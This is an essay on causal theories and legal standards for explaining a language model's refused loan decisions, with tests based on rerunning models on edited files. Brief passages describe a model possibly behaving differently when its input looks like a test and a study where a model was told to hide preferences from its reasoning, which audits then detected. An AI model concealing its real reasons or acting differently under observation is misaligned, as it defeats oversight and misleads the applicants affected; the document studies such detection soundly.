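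When people explain an event, they tend to pick causes that are abnormal, that someone intended, or that someone could have controlled. In one experiment Miller describes, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people about a man who died in a car crash on his way home. In one version he had taken an unusual route, and in another he had left work unusually early. When people completed the sentence "If only…", they mostly changed whichever detail was unusual, although the crash depended on both the route and the time.

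Much of this research used short stories about everyday events and human behaviour, so applying it to lenders' letters involves some extrapolation. If the findings do carry over, people would probably select the missed payment, which is unusual, over the income, which is the same every month. Acting on that cause would work in version B but not in version A. Miller's findings describe which explanations people give and like, so they concern plausibility more than faithfulness. They are a good guide to presenting causes once someone has identified them.

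### Causes as things one could change

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives the account of causation that best fits experiments on a model. On his view, an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if certain factors had been different. A factor is a cause if some intervention on it would change the outcome.

For Woodward, an intervention must alone determine the factor's value, overriding whatever normally does. It must also affect the outcome only through that factor and be independent of the outcome's other causes. For example, a barometer's needle falls before storms, but pushing it down by hand does not bring one on, so the needle's position is not a cause of the storm. Similarly, applicants from one postcode might get more refusals because incomes there are low. If changing only the postcode never changes the decision, the postcode isn't a cause of the refusals,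 however well it predicts them.

An intervention on a factor must affect the decision only through that factor, and edits to a text can easily violate this requirement. Replacing "one missed payment" with "no missed payments" changes the payment record and little else. Deleting the paragraph on payment history also removes the evidence that the applicant has ever repaid a debt. If the decision then changed, it would be unclear whether the cause was removing the missed payment or removing the evidence of repayment.

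Woodward requires a causal relationship to remain stable under some interventions, but not in all circumstances. An explanation is better the more questions it answers about what would have happened under different conditions. "Your income was too low" answers one such question roughly. "We would have approved the loan at 2,600 euros a month, even with the missed payment" answers it more precisely and also rules out version A.

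Some explanations don't seem to be causal. Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, gives the example of sticks thrown spinning into the air. At any moment, more of them are nearly horizontal than nearly vertical, because there are more ways for a stick to be horizontal. This is a fact of geometry and cannot cause anything. Lipton concludes that not all explanations are causal, though he thinks very many are. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, argues that every explanation of a particular event is causal, because explaining an event means giving information about its causal history.

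The law may also require more than a causal explanation. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) treats an explanation as an answer to a question that helps someone understand, and notes that legal explanations can go beyond purely causal accounts. An applicant might reasonably ask why a lender should care about one missed payment, and the answer would be a justification, perhaps that people who miss payments default more often. But this justification would be just as good if the model had ignored the missed payment, so a lender can add it to the causal explanation but not send it instead.

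### The refused loan in equations

Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the outcome would have happened but for a given fact. The two versions of the loan case show where this test works and where it fails. A structural causal model makes the comparison exact. It consists of variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the others. The equations work like instructions in a program. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and lets the other equations run as before.

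Let I be 1 if the applicant's income is 2,100 euros and 0 if it is higher. Let P be 1 if the file shows a missed payment and 0 if it does not. Let R be 1 if the model refuses the loan. The two versions then differ in a single equation:

- Version A: R = max(I, P), so either fact is enough.
- Version B: R = min(I, P), so refusal requires both.

In the actual file, I and P are both 1, so R is 1 in both versions. In version B, setting I to 0 gives min(0, 1) = 0, and setting P to 0 gives the same result. The model would have approved the loan if either fact had been absent, so each is a cause under the but-for test. In version A, setting I to 0 gives max(0, 1) = 1, and setting P to 0 gives max(1, 0) = 1. Applied strictly, the test therefore implies that neither the income nor the missed payment caused the refusal, although nothing else in the file counted against the applicant.

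This weakness is well known, and Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), designed a definition of "actual cause" partly to deal with it. Their idea is to apply the but-for test under changed circumstances, with restrictions on which changes are allowed. In their notation, M is the causal model, u is the background situation, and φ is the outcome. The expression (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] ¬φ means that in this model and situation, setting X to x′ would prevent the outcome. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

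- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. Both the cause and the outcome actually occurred.
- **AC2:** The variables can be divided into a group Z, which includes X, and a group W, so that two things hold for some values x′ and w′.
  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ. Changing X prevents the outcome when W has the values w′.
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the actual values. As long as X keeps its actual value, the outcome still occurs, even if only some of W changes and any of the other variables stay as they were.
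- **AC3:** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2. This prevents "low income and a foreign-sounding name" from counting as a cause when the name made no difference.

We can test income in version A by putting the payment record in W and setting it to clean. With a clean record, a higher income leads to approval, so (a) holds. With the original income, the model refuses whether or not the record is clean, so (b) holds. Low income is therefore an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so is the missed payment.

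Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later changed AC2 so that the test may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, where w is the actual value of W. Part (b) then holds automatically, so the definition omits it. In version A, the payment record can now be held only at "missed", so changing the income alone never leads to approval, but changing both the income and the payment record does. The cause is therefore the low income and the missed payment together, and each fact is only "part of a cause".

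Halpern illustrates the same two structures with a forest fire, where lightning and an arsonist's match are either each enough or both necessary. He sees advantages in both definitions' results. The older definition fits people's tendency to call each of two sufficient events a cause, but only the 2015 definition distinguishes the two structures. The second advantage seems more important for someone who has to write to the applicant, because a joint cause correctly implies that the applicant would have to change both facts.

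### The NESS test

Legal scholars have their own solution to overdetermination, the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the idea, and Richard Wright developed it over several decades, most recently replying to critics in *The NESS Account of Natural Causation* (2011). In *Causation and the Law* (2001), Fumerton and Kress called Wright's work the most successful and influential in its area in recent years.

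Under the test, a fact is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual facts that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it. In version A, low income is sufficient by itself. Removing it leaves an empty set, which is not sufficient, so low income is a cause. The missed payment is a cause for the same reason. In version B, the two facts are sufficient only together, so each is again a cause.

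| Test | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | neither fact | each fact |
| Halpern and Pearl (2005) | each fact | each fact |
| Halpern (2015) | both facts jointly | each fact |
| NESS | each fact | each fact |

The main criticism of the NESS test is that it does not define "sufficient". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) states the test step by step and argues that a definition is badly needed. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, uses structural equations to supply one. A set of facts is sufficient if the equation gives the same outcome whatever values the other variables take. This is hard to verify for a forest fire, because nobody knows the true equation, but anyone can verify it for a loan model with two yes-or-no facts by checking all four combinations.

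NESS and the 2005 definition each give the same list of causes for version A as for version B. Like a US credit notice that names both facts, the list does not show whether one change would be enough. The but-for test and Halpern's 2015 definition do distinguish the versions, but telling someone that "neither fact caused it" is unhelpful.

Lipton suggests another way to describe such cases. When a fox kills a rabbit in an area full of foxes, that fox's location explains the death poorly, because another fox would probably have killed the rabbit anyway. The high fox population is a better explanation, because with far fewer foxes the rabbit would probably have lived. In version A, the corresponding explanation is that the file contained at least one disqualifying fact. Without any, the model would have approved the loan. The applicant would still need to know that there were two such facts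 and what they were.

### When the choice of variables changes the verdict

Version A of the program might check income first and look at the payment record only if the income is high enough. The variable Q is 1 if the program refuses because of the payment record. Q then equals P when I is 0, and is 0 otherwise, while R = max(I, Q). Every possible file gets the same decision as before. But for the actual applicant, the program stopped at income, so Q was 0. Halpern's 2015 test allows Q to be held at 0, and a higher income then leads to approval. Low income is now a cause by itself, and the missed payment is not part of any cause. If the program checked payments first, the missed payment would be the sole cause.

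Halpern gets the same kind of result by adding a variable to the forest fire example. Critics can fairly object that what counts as a cause seems to depend on how somebody chose to describe the situation. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that this makes judgments of actual causation subjective to a degree, and ask what makes a causal model appropriate. Halpern and Pearl consider the dependence an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model better represents the world, a question lawyers already argue about. The definition of actual causation is also disputed. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) gives twelve distinct formal definitions, and Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any one is right.

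For a computer system, someone with access to the program could settle part of this dispute by finding out whether it checks income first. A variable such as Q belongs in the causal model if and only if it corresponds to something in the program. Rerunning the system on changed files therefore cannot always identify the actual cause, because two systems can make the same decision on every file but reach it in different ways.

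Other claims do not depend on the internal variables. In version A, the applicant would have had to change both facts to alter the decision, regardless of whether the program checks income first, payments first, or both at once. An explanation that covers only which changes to the file would have altered the decision therefore avoids most of the dispute over definitions.

The lender must still choose the input variables. It could treat "payment record" as one factor or divide it into the number, size and dates of missed payments. If it leaves out the wording of the applicant's letter, its tests cannot reveal whether that wording affected the decision. A lender should therefore state which factors it tested and which values it tried, so that an authority can try others.

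### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Researchers in formal logic have developed a way to describe all these possible changes at once. They start with a decision function that assigns an outcome to every combination of features and then define two kinds of explanation for a single decision.

An abductive explanation, also called a sufficient reason, is a minimal set of features whose actual values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. Removing any feature from the set would break the guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values could be changed, with all others held fixed, to produce a different decision. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) treats abductive explanations as answers to "Why?" and contrastive explanations as answers to "Why not?"

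| | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | {income}; {payment record} | {income, payment record} |
| Version B | {income, payment record} | {income}; {payment record} |

The two columns swap between the versions because every contrastive explanation must include at least one feature from every sufficient reason. Suppose an applicant changes some features but leaves one sufficient reason untouched. By definition, that reason still guarantees refusal, so the changes cannot help. If the applicant instead changes at least one feature in every sufficient reason, the unchanged features do not contain a complete one and cannot guarantee refusal. Some values of the changed features must therefore lead to approval.

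A hitting set for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. The contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons, and vice versa. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* established this duality for machine-learning models, building on earlier work by the computer scientist Raymond Reiter.

For example, suppose the model refuses anyone with a low income, and also refuses anyone who has missed a payment and asks for a large loan. If an applicant meets all three conditions, the refusal has two sufficient reasons, {income} and {payment record, loan amount}. To get approval, the applicant must change income and at least one of the other two, so the contrastive explanations are {income, payment record} and {income, loan amount}. Arunkumar relies on this result to test whether acting on an explanation would work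 under rules like those for public housing.

If the only variables are the facts in the file and the decision, a fact passes the NESS test exactly when it belongs to some sufficient reason, and the causes under Halpern's 2015 definition are exactly the contrastive explanations. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) reports that, because of the duality, a feature appears in some sufficient reason if and only if it appears in some contrastive explanation. A plain list of relevant factors is therefore the same whichever kind of explanation the lender starts from. The list leaves out how the factors are grouped, which is the difference between version A and version B.

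In *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021), a contrastive explanation only has to name features that could change the decision if they took other values in their range. The set {income} would qualify even if approval required an income of a million euros a month. To be useful to an applicant, the explanation must also give a value that would change the decision, preferably one the applicant could reach.

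The methods in this literature can compute exact answers for decision lists and other models that a logic solver can handle. But *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines both kinds of explanation over a fixed set of features, which a free-text loan file doesn't have. If the model always gives the same answer to the same file, one approval after a changed income still proves that income could have changed the decision. To prove that low income was sufficient for refusal, however, the lender would have to rule out approval for every possible file with that income, which no sample of refusals can do.

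## A testable standard for explaining a model's decision

EU and US law both require an explanation to be true, and EU law also requires it to be understandable. Theories of causation make "true" precise enough to test. Together, the law and these theories suggest six conditions for an explanation of a model's decision. The conditions are a new proposal that no statute, court or regulator has adopted, and some have a much firmer legal basis than others.

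1. **Contrast.** The explanation states the foil, as in "refused and not approved".
2. **Causal truth.** Each cited factor changes the chance of the outcome in the model that made the decision.
3. **Coverage.** Some change to the cited factors would reverse the decision, or the explanation tells the applicant that nothing would.
4. **No material omission.** The explanation leaves out no factor that made a real difference, above all no unlawful one.
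5. **Intelligibility.** The recipient can understand it.
6. **Checkability.** Someone other than the explainer can test whether it is true.

### Contrast and causal truth

The basis for requiring a stated foil is thin, because no statute mentions one. The closest support comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union, which said that it might suffice to tell the person how far other data "would have led to a different result". That makes sense only if both sides know which result they mean. In the United States, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the credit rule, lets lenders choose reasons by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed, so approval is the implied foil. Without a stated foil, nobody can tell which comparison to test, and a lender can state it by adding one clause to a letter.

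The requirement of causal truth has a firmer legal basis. The EU court requires the controller to explain the procedure "actually applied", and the CFPB comment requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". In the comment's example, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" as a reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. An explanation must therefore give the true reason, even if another would sound more plausible.

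Neither text uses the word "cause", though, and a lender could argue that its model "considered" everything in the file. The duty to give *principal* reasons better supports a causal reading, since a fact that didn't affect the decision can hardly be a principal reason for it.

The explanation must also concern the right decision-maker. If an applicant passes an automated score and a person then refuses the loan, the comment requires reasons from the person's assessment, so even an accurate account of the model would not satisfy it.

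### Measuring a factor's effect

Because sampling can change the decision from one run to the next, a single rerun cannot show what a factor did. The effect of a factor is better defined as a difference between two rates:

effect = refusal rate on the original file − refusal rate with that factor changed

Both rates come from running the model many times, with the same version, instruction and settings as in the original decision. A positive effect means that the factor counted against the applicant, and a negative one means that it helped. Suppose the lender's model gives varying answers, and the lender runs each version of the refused applicant's file 100 times:

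| File | Refusal rate | Effect | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 90% | | |
| no missed payment | 60% | 30 points | ±11 points |
| higher income | 85% | 5 points | ±9 points |
| both changed | 10% | 80 points | ±8 points |

The margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n), where p and q are the two refusal rates and n is the number of runs on each file.

The missed payment clearly counted against the applicant. Raising income alone has an effect too small to distinguish from chance. But once the payment record is clean, a higher income lowers the refusal rate from 60% to 10%, so a lender that tested one factor at a time would miss most of income's effect. Version A of the loan case is the extreme example. Either fact is enough for refusal there, so changing only one has no effect and the refusal rate stays at 100%. A cited factor should therefore pass if changing it has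 an effect either alone or once other cited factors have changed as well.

The effect also depends on the new value, so raising the applicant's income to 2,150 euros is a different test from raising it to 10,000. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured how often changing one factor changed the outputs of eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models. In one task, the models rated how risky a prompt was and named the features that had influenced the rating most. Replacing the passage behind the first-named feature with one from a contrasting category changed the rating 71% of the time, while replacing it with another passage of the same kind changed it 31% of the time.

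### How large an effect must be

If changing a detail in a file, such as a patient's race, alters some decisions, that is evidence that the detail mattered only if more decisions change than when the same file is rerun unchanged. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites measurements by Song and colleagues, who reran a clinical AI agent on unchanged prompts. The agent's action differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs overall, ranging from 2.2% for decisions about intensive care to 17.9% for caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

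Models' hiring decisions also vary on identical inputs. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) had models score the same 572 CVs seven times. The shortlist changed by up to 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 30% for GPT-6 Luna, partly because the models' coarse scores produced ties at the cut-off.

Comparing rates over many runs reduces this problem. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) repeated its baseline measurements, and the rates drifted by an average of 1.1 percentage points on triage questions and 1.7 on a test of social bias. The influences it tested moved the same rates by 15.0 and 17.7 points.

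There is a separate legal question of how large a real effect must be before the lender has to mention it, and no law gives a figure. A reasonable rule would require the lender to cite the ordinary factors with the largest effects, and enough of them that changing them together would make approval more likely than refusal. The lender should also have to cite any factor the law forbids if the lender can distinguish its effect from chance, because a ban on using someone's religion has no exception for small effects.

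Small effects are hard to detect in a single file. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, the gap between religions was 3.7 points. To detect an effect that size in a file the model refuses half the time, a lender would need about 1,400 runs of each version. The average gap could also come from a large effect on a few borderline applicants and almost none on most others. An authority looking for discrimination should therefore test many files, but a particular applicant still needs runs on their own file.

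Sometimes the main thing to report is that the model's answer varies between runs. *Thought Branches* (2025) ran résumé-screening prompts 100 times each and selected eight with variable answers, to which the model said yes 46.3% of the time on average. Because these prompts were chosen for their variability, they do not show how common the problem is. But if a lender's model varied this much on an applicant's file, a letter that listed only the applicant's shortcomings would be misleading, since another run could easily have approved the loan and nothing in the file explains the difference.

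### Coverage and recourse validity

A letter can cite a true cause of a decision and still be useless to someone who acts on it. Arunkumar says an explanation has "recourse validity" if some change to the factors it cites would reverse the decision while the request stays the same. For example, a student who is refused a grant and applies for a different one has changed the request, and so has not obtained recourse for the refusal.

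Arunkumar's November 2026 study measures how often language models' explanations have this property. A rule system makes every decision, and the language model only explains it after seeing the request, the refusal and normally the rules. The study therefore shows how well models describe reasons that are available to them, not whether they can report the reasons for their own decisions.

The study covers seven rule systems. Three decide on US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four on software requests, such as whether a user may edit a document. Arunkumar drew 420 refusals from them, half with several reasons and half with one, and collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models. Another language model listed the factors each explanation cited, and a program checked whether any change to those factors would lead to approval. The resulting verdicts matched Arunkumar's hand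 labels on 95% of 200 explanations.

Among refusals with several reasons, 17,859 explanations gave at least one true reason in full. For 37% of these explanations, no change to the cited facts would have reversed the refusal. The share was 79% for Gemma-3-12B, a small open model. For these refusals, knowing that an explanation cited a true reason did not help predict whether it gave recourse.

The duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations predicts this failure. Changing the facts in one reason leads to approval only if that reason shares a fact with every other reason. In six of the seven systems, no reason met this condition in 95% to 100% of the refusals that had several. In the seventh, all the reasons involved the user's role, so changing the facts in any one of them was enough for approval.

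The five frontier models that Arunkumar tested gave recourse in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest open models. But the frontier models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. On these harder cases, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna each scored 76% at low reasoning effort. At high effort, Sonnet rose to 93% and Luna to 88%, but Haiku only to 78%.

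Telling a model to name every rule behind the refusal helped the weaker models by 14 to 61 points and the frontier models by at most 5. Asking instead what the person would need to change made almost no difference for the three small models Arunkumar tested.

These results somewhat overstate the models' performance, because an explanation counts as recourse-valid if *any* change to the facts it cites would work, even one it never suggests. Arunkumar also had 13 models write to the applicant and then applied exactly the changes they proposed. Those changes worked for 8% to 56% of explanations, depending on the model, although 37% to 95% were recourse-valid.

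Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model in the study, gave recourse in 97% of cases when it was given the rules and 58% when it was not. On public housing, the rate fell from 100% to 15%. If a frontier model itself decided to refuse the loan, there may be no complete set of rules to give it. The comparison is imperfect because a model might have more information about its own reasons than about an outside rule system.

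The coverage condition has a second half because some people could not make any change that would help. In the benefit systems, a fixed fact such as citizenship or a past conviction was often enough for refusal. Among the possible combinations of facts with several reasons for refusal, this left no achievable remedy in 45% for food assistance, 70% for student aid and 86% for public housing. Real applicants may be distributed very differently across these combinations. People in this position should be told that nothing would help, so that they don't sell a home trying to qualify. The study did not measure whether models' explanations include this information.

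The condition needs two adjustments for a language model. Because the model's output varies, "reverse" has to mean that approval becomes more likely than refusal. In the table of refusal rates, the missed payment is a cause, but a letter that cited it alone would not meet the condition, because the model would still refuse 60% of the time after the applicant fixed it. And because testing a sample of files cannot prove that no change would reverse the refusal, the lender can only say that none of the changes it tried did.

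Causal truth excludes factors that had no effect, so a lender cannot satisfy the coverage condition by citing everything in the file.

The legal basis for coverage is moderate at best. The GDPR gives people a right to contest a decision, which means arguing that it was wrong rather than learning how to qualify next time. The EU court's example about different data supports the condition more directly. US law offers less support. According to the CFPB comment, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so a lender that follows it could omit the fifth of five independent reasons.

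### Material omissions

The duty not to omit important factors is firm, at least in the United States, where a lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any principal reason. But a small effect of religion or ethnicity might not be a principal reason. In the EU, the basis for disclosing such an effect is the purpose of the right of access. The Court of Justice of the European Union has said that this right must let people ensure that their data are "processed in a lawful manner". The GDPR also restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data such as religion.

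The European consumer organisation BEUC goes further in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It argues that an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act should enable people to recognise a violation of their rights. This is an advocacy position that Article 86 does not expressly state.

An explanation can be useful to an applicant and still conceal discrimination. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed GDPR experts several kinds of explanation for a refused loan. One kind listed similar applicants whom the model would have approved. By a small majority, the experts thought this kind suitable for contesting the decision, but they considered it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One wrote that it seemed great for making a customer happy but did not help to assess the risk of discrimination.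 Only nine experts completed the questionnaire, so this is weak evidence about legal opinion. Still, a lender can correctly tell an applicant that a higher income would have led to approval even if the model also penalised the applicant's religion.

The omitted factor may not be in the applicant's file. Some deployers' software retrieves past cases and shows them to the model. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that the recorded outcomes of such cases shifted approval decisions by 54 points for a DeepSeek model and by about 31 points for two others. If a refusal depended on which cases the software retrieved, the applicant could not learn this from a letter about income and payments.

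Not every omission is material. In another task, Pawar and colleagues had models match clients with financial advisers and name the three most influential facts about each client. In 57.6% of answers, changing at least one unnamed fact altered the recommendation more often than changing the least influential named fact. But each fact's score came from only three runs, so a single different output could decide the comparison. The three named facts also had a slightly higher average score than the three strongest unnamed ones, 0.584 against 0.561.

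To catch the omissions that matter most, a lender should test the forbidden factors and their likely stand-ins, such as names, postcodes and language.

### Intelligibility and checkability

Intelligibility has the most explicit legal basis of the six. The GDPR requires information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", and Article 86 of the AI Act, as given by the AI Act Service Desk, requires "clear and meaningful explanations". Neither law says how to test this. Expert approval would be a poor test, since the legal experts in the study by State and colleagues often struggled with the explanations, especially the charts. They preferred plain text alongside any chart, and one suggested starting with a short version and offering more detail on request. The study also identified a conflict between how much an explanation contains and how easy it is to understand.

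A more direct test would be to give the letter to people like the recipient and ask them which changes would lead to approval. Arunkumar tried something similar with six language models as readers. When an explanation gave only one of several true reasons, the readers chose changes that addressed every reason in only 1% to 4% of trials. When it gave all the reasons, they did so in 11% to 96% of trials, depending on the reader. These readers were not people, but the wide range suggests that some recipients can get a complete explanation and still not know what to change.

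The GDPR gives a data-protection authority access to "all information necessary for the performance of its tasks", which is a strong legal basis for checking an explanation. The applicant has only a weak basis, because the EU court did not recognise a right to verify that an explanation is true.

To check an effect, someone else has to run the same model on the same files and get refusal rates that match within the margin of error. That person needs the exact model version, the full instruction, the settings and any material the software retrieved, but not the model's weights. The check becomes impossible once the provider withdraws that version. Saved outputs would let an authority recalculate the rates, though it would have to trust that the lender had saved all of them.

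### Why the standard does not require the mechanism

None of the six conditions requires an account of how the model's internal components produced the refusal. The person affected could not use one, and EU law does not require one. The guidelines that the Court of Justice of the European Union cited call for the criteria behind a decision but "not necessarily a complex explanation of the algorithms used". As version A showed, an applicant can learn which changes would have led to approval without knowing whether the system checked income or payments first.

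Without an account of the mechanism, tests on changed files establish only how the model treats those files, and in a few situations an authority may need to know more. If changing the postcode changes the decision, the test shows that the postcode mattered, but not whether the model used it to infer ethnicity or to estimate property values, and the legal consequences could differ. A model might also behave differently when its input looks like a test, and reruns would then misrepresent how it makes ordinary decisions.

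An authority has the clearest reason to ask for the mechanism behind a model's decision after a serious incident. The EU's Code of Practice asks providers for a root cause analysis, and to prevent a recurrence, a provider has to know whether the cause will operate on untried inputs. Knowing the mechanism could help, if the provider can find it. But the authority would still want to see the predicted change in the model's output, because an account of the internals is very hard to check if it makes no predictions about behaviour.

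## Rerunning the model on changed inputs

A lender can test causal truth directly by changing a fact in the applicant's file and rerunning the model many times, because the standard defines a factor's effect as the resulting difference in refusal rates. The lender does not need to see inside the model. It is hard, though, to choose what to change and to keep everything else the same.

### Counterfactual explanations

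Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining automated decisions by telling people which changes to the inputs would have altered the result, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured it. They define a counterfactual explanation as one that gives the actual values of some variables and other values that would have changed the result if every other variable had stayed the same. Ideally it describes the smallest such change. But they would often give people several explanations, because the smallest change may involve something a person cannot alter.

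For a model that turns numbers into a score, a computer can search for the smallest change. It looks for a changed file x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the model's score for the changed file, y′ is the target score, and d is the distance from the original file x. The search raises λ until the score is close enough to the target.

The results depend heavily on how d measures distance. In one test, a small neural network predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With a plain squared distance, the search produced earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. Dividing each change by how much that variable usually varies fixed this. One Black student's explanation was then that a higher exam score and being white would have led to an average prediction, which showed that the model used race.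 But Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation leaving race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

Free text and random sampling make the search harder. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) points out that a prompt is a sequence of words with no fixed list of variables, and that pieces of it can be removed in many ways. The output is also text rather than a score, though this matters less for a loan because the text contains a decision. The most serious problem is random sampling, because rerunning the model on the same prompt might change the result.

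When a model's output varies between runs, one solution is to explain a rate or an average over many runs. In one experiment, GPT-2, an older model, received the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. Most of the stories had a negative tone. Without the word "horrible", the average tone became positive, although some stories were still negative. The explanation is then the smallest set of words whose removal moves the average across a chosen threshold. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) similarly suggests asking whether a changed input makes a clearly different output sufficiently probable. For a refused loan, the natural threshold is a refusal rate of 50%.

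### The refused loan, step by step

The lender starts with the foil, which is approval of the same request. It should count approvals as well as refusals, because a careless edit could lower the refusal rate without producing more approvals. For example, if the model is instructed to send contradictory files to a loan officer, an edit that makes the documents contradict each other could turn refusals into referrals.

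Next, the lender lists the factors to test. It can take them from its instruction to the model, the file and the model's chain-of-thought, and should add the forbidden factors and their likely stand-ins. Arcuschin and colleagues automated this step by having a language model read 30 inputs for each task and suggest what might matter. Goethals and colleagues avoid guessing by masking each word or sentence in turn. But masking shows only what happens when information is missing, so masking an applicant's income doesn't show how the model would respond to a higher income.

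The lender then edits the file, changing the fact everywhere it appears. It can't rely on the model to identify an edit that would reverse the decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually generated edits much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest edit, they typically generated one too small to change the answer.

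Suppose the lender now runs each version of the refused applicant's file 100 times, with these invented results:

| File | Refusals in 100 runs | Effect | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 92 | | |
| income raised | 90 | 2 points | ±8 points |
| missed payment removed | 89 | 3 points | ±8 points |
| both changed | 6 | 86 points | ±7 points |

A lender that tested one factor at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered, because the model behaves almost as in version A of the case, where either fact alone is enough for refusal. An accurate letter would say that a higher income or a clean payment record alone would have made little or no difference, but both together would very probably have led to approval. It should also give the higher income the lender tested.

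The algorithm that Goethals and colleagues describe would find this pair because it tests single changes first, then combinations of those that failed. But in most of their tests, they ran each version only ten times. With so few runs, a file that the model refuses 60% of the time would appear to fall below the 50% threshold about one time in six.

### How many runs and how many combinations

The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. To tell a refusal rate p from a refusal rate q, the lender needs about

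n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

runs of each version. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 50% and 40%, this is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 runs per version.

Detecting small effects takes far more runs. The lender would need about 1,500 runs per version to tell 92% from 89%. At refusal rates near 50%, detecting the 3.7-point gap between religions would take about 2,860 runs per version. With 1,400, the lender would have only an even chance of detecting it. Ten runs of each version would usually be enough to reveal the effect of changing both income and payment record.

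Setting the temperature to zero, where the provider allows it, doesn't reliably remove the need to repeat runs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites work that traced varying outputs to server load. The number of requests a server processes together can affect the results.

Testing every combination of factors is a bigger problem than repeating each test. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 versions of a file, which at 385 runs each means about 394,000 runs. Testing only single factors and pairs takes 56 versions and about 21,600 runs, but would miss effects that appear only when three or more factors change together.

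The lender can use fewer runs by first changing all ten factors at once. If the model still refuses, the lender can report that even changing everything it tested did not help. If the model approves, the lender restores the original facts one at a time and undoes any restoration that brings back the refusal. This takes only 11 edited versions. As long as making fewer changes never helps the applicant, the method finds a set of changes that leads to approval but would not if any of them were dropped. It finds only one such set, even if there are others. In version B, where refusal requires both facts, restoring income first gives the answer "payment record" and restoring the payment record first gives "income", so the lender should try more than one order.

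### What edited inputs have revealed

The best evidence for the method comes from tests with a known answer. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise particular attributes without mentioning this in its reasoning. Their procedure, which edits an attribute and compares the decisions, found 34 of 40 such hidden preferences and identified the direction correctly each time. The six misses came from the step that checks whether the reasoning mentions the attribute, so they aren't evidence that the edits failed.

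The same procedure found mostly small effects that models had not been told to produce. Across hiring, lending and university admissions, effects rarely mentioned in the models' reasoning were about 2 to 6 percentage points. All 22 effects of gender favoured women, and all 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured minority groups. An explanation would have to include such an effect whichever group it favoured.

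Tests of newer models have found that changing the name has less effect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests contained job applications, loan files and emergency cases that differed only in the person's name. After correction for multiple testing, none of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting rates between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of less than half a point.

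These results do not necessarily contradict the earlier ones. Arcuschin and colleagues tested mostly 2025 models that wrote out their reasoning, and their edits included pronouns and explicit statements as well as names. Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning off where they could and used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision. Findings from either study may not hold for a lender's own model and instruction.

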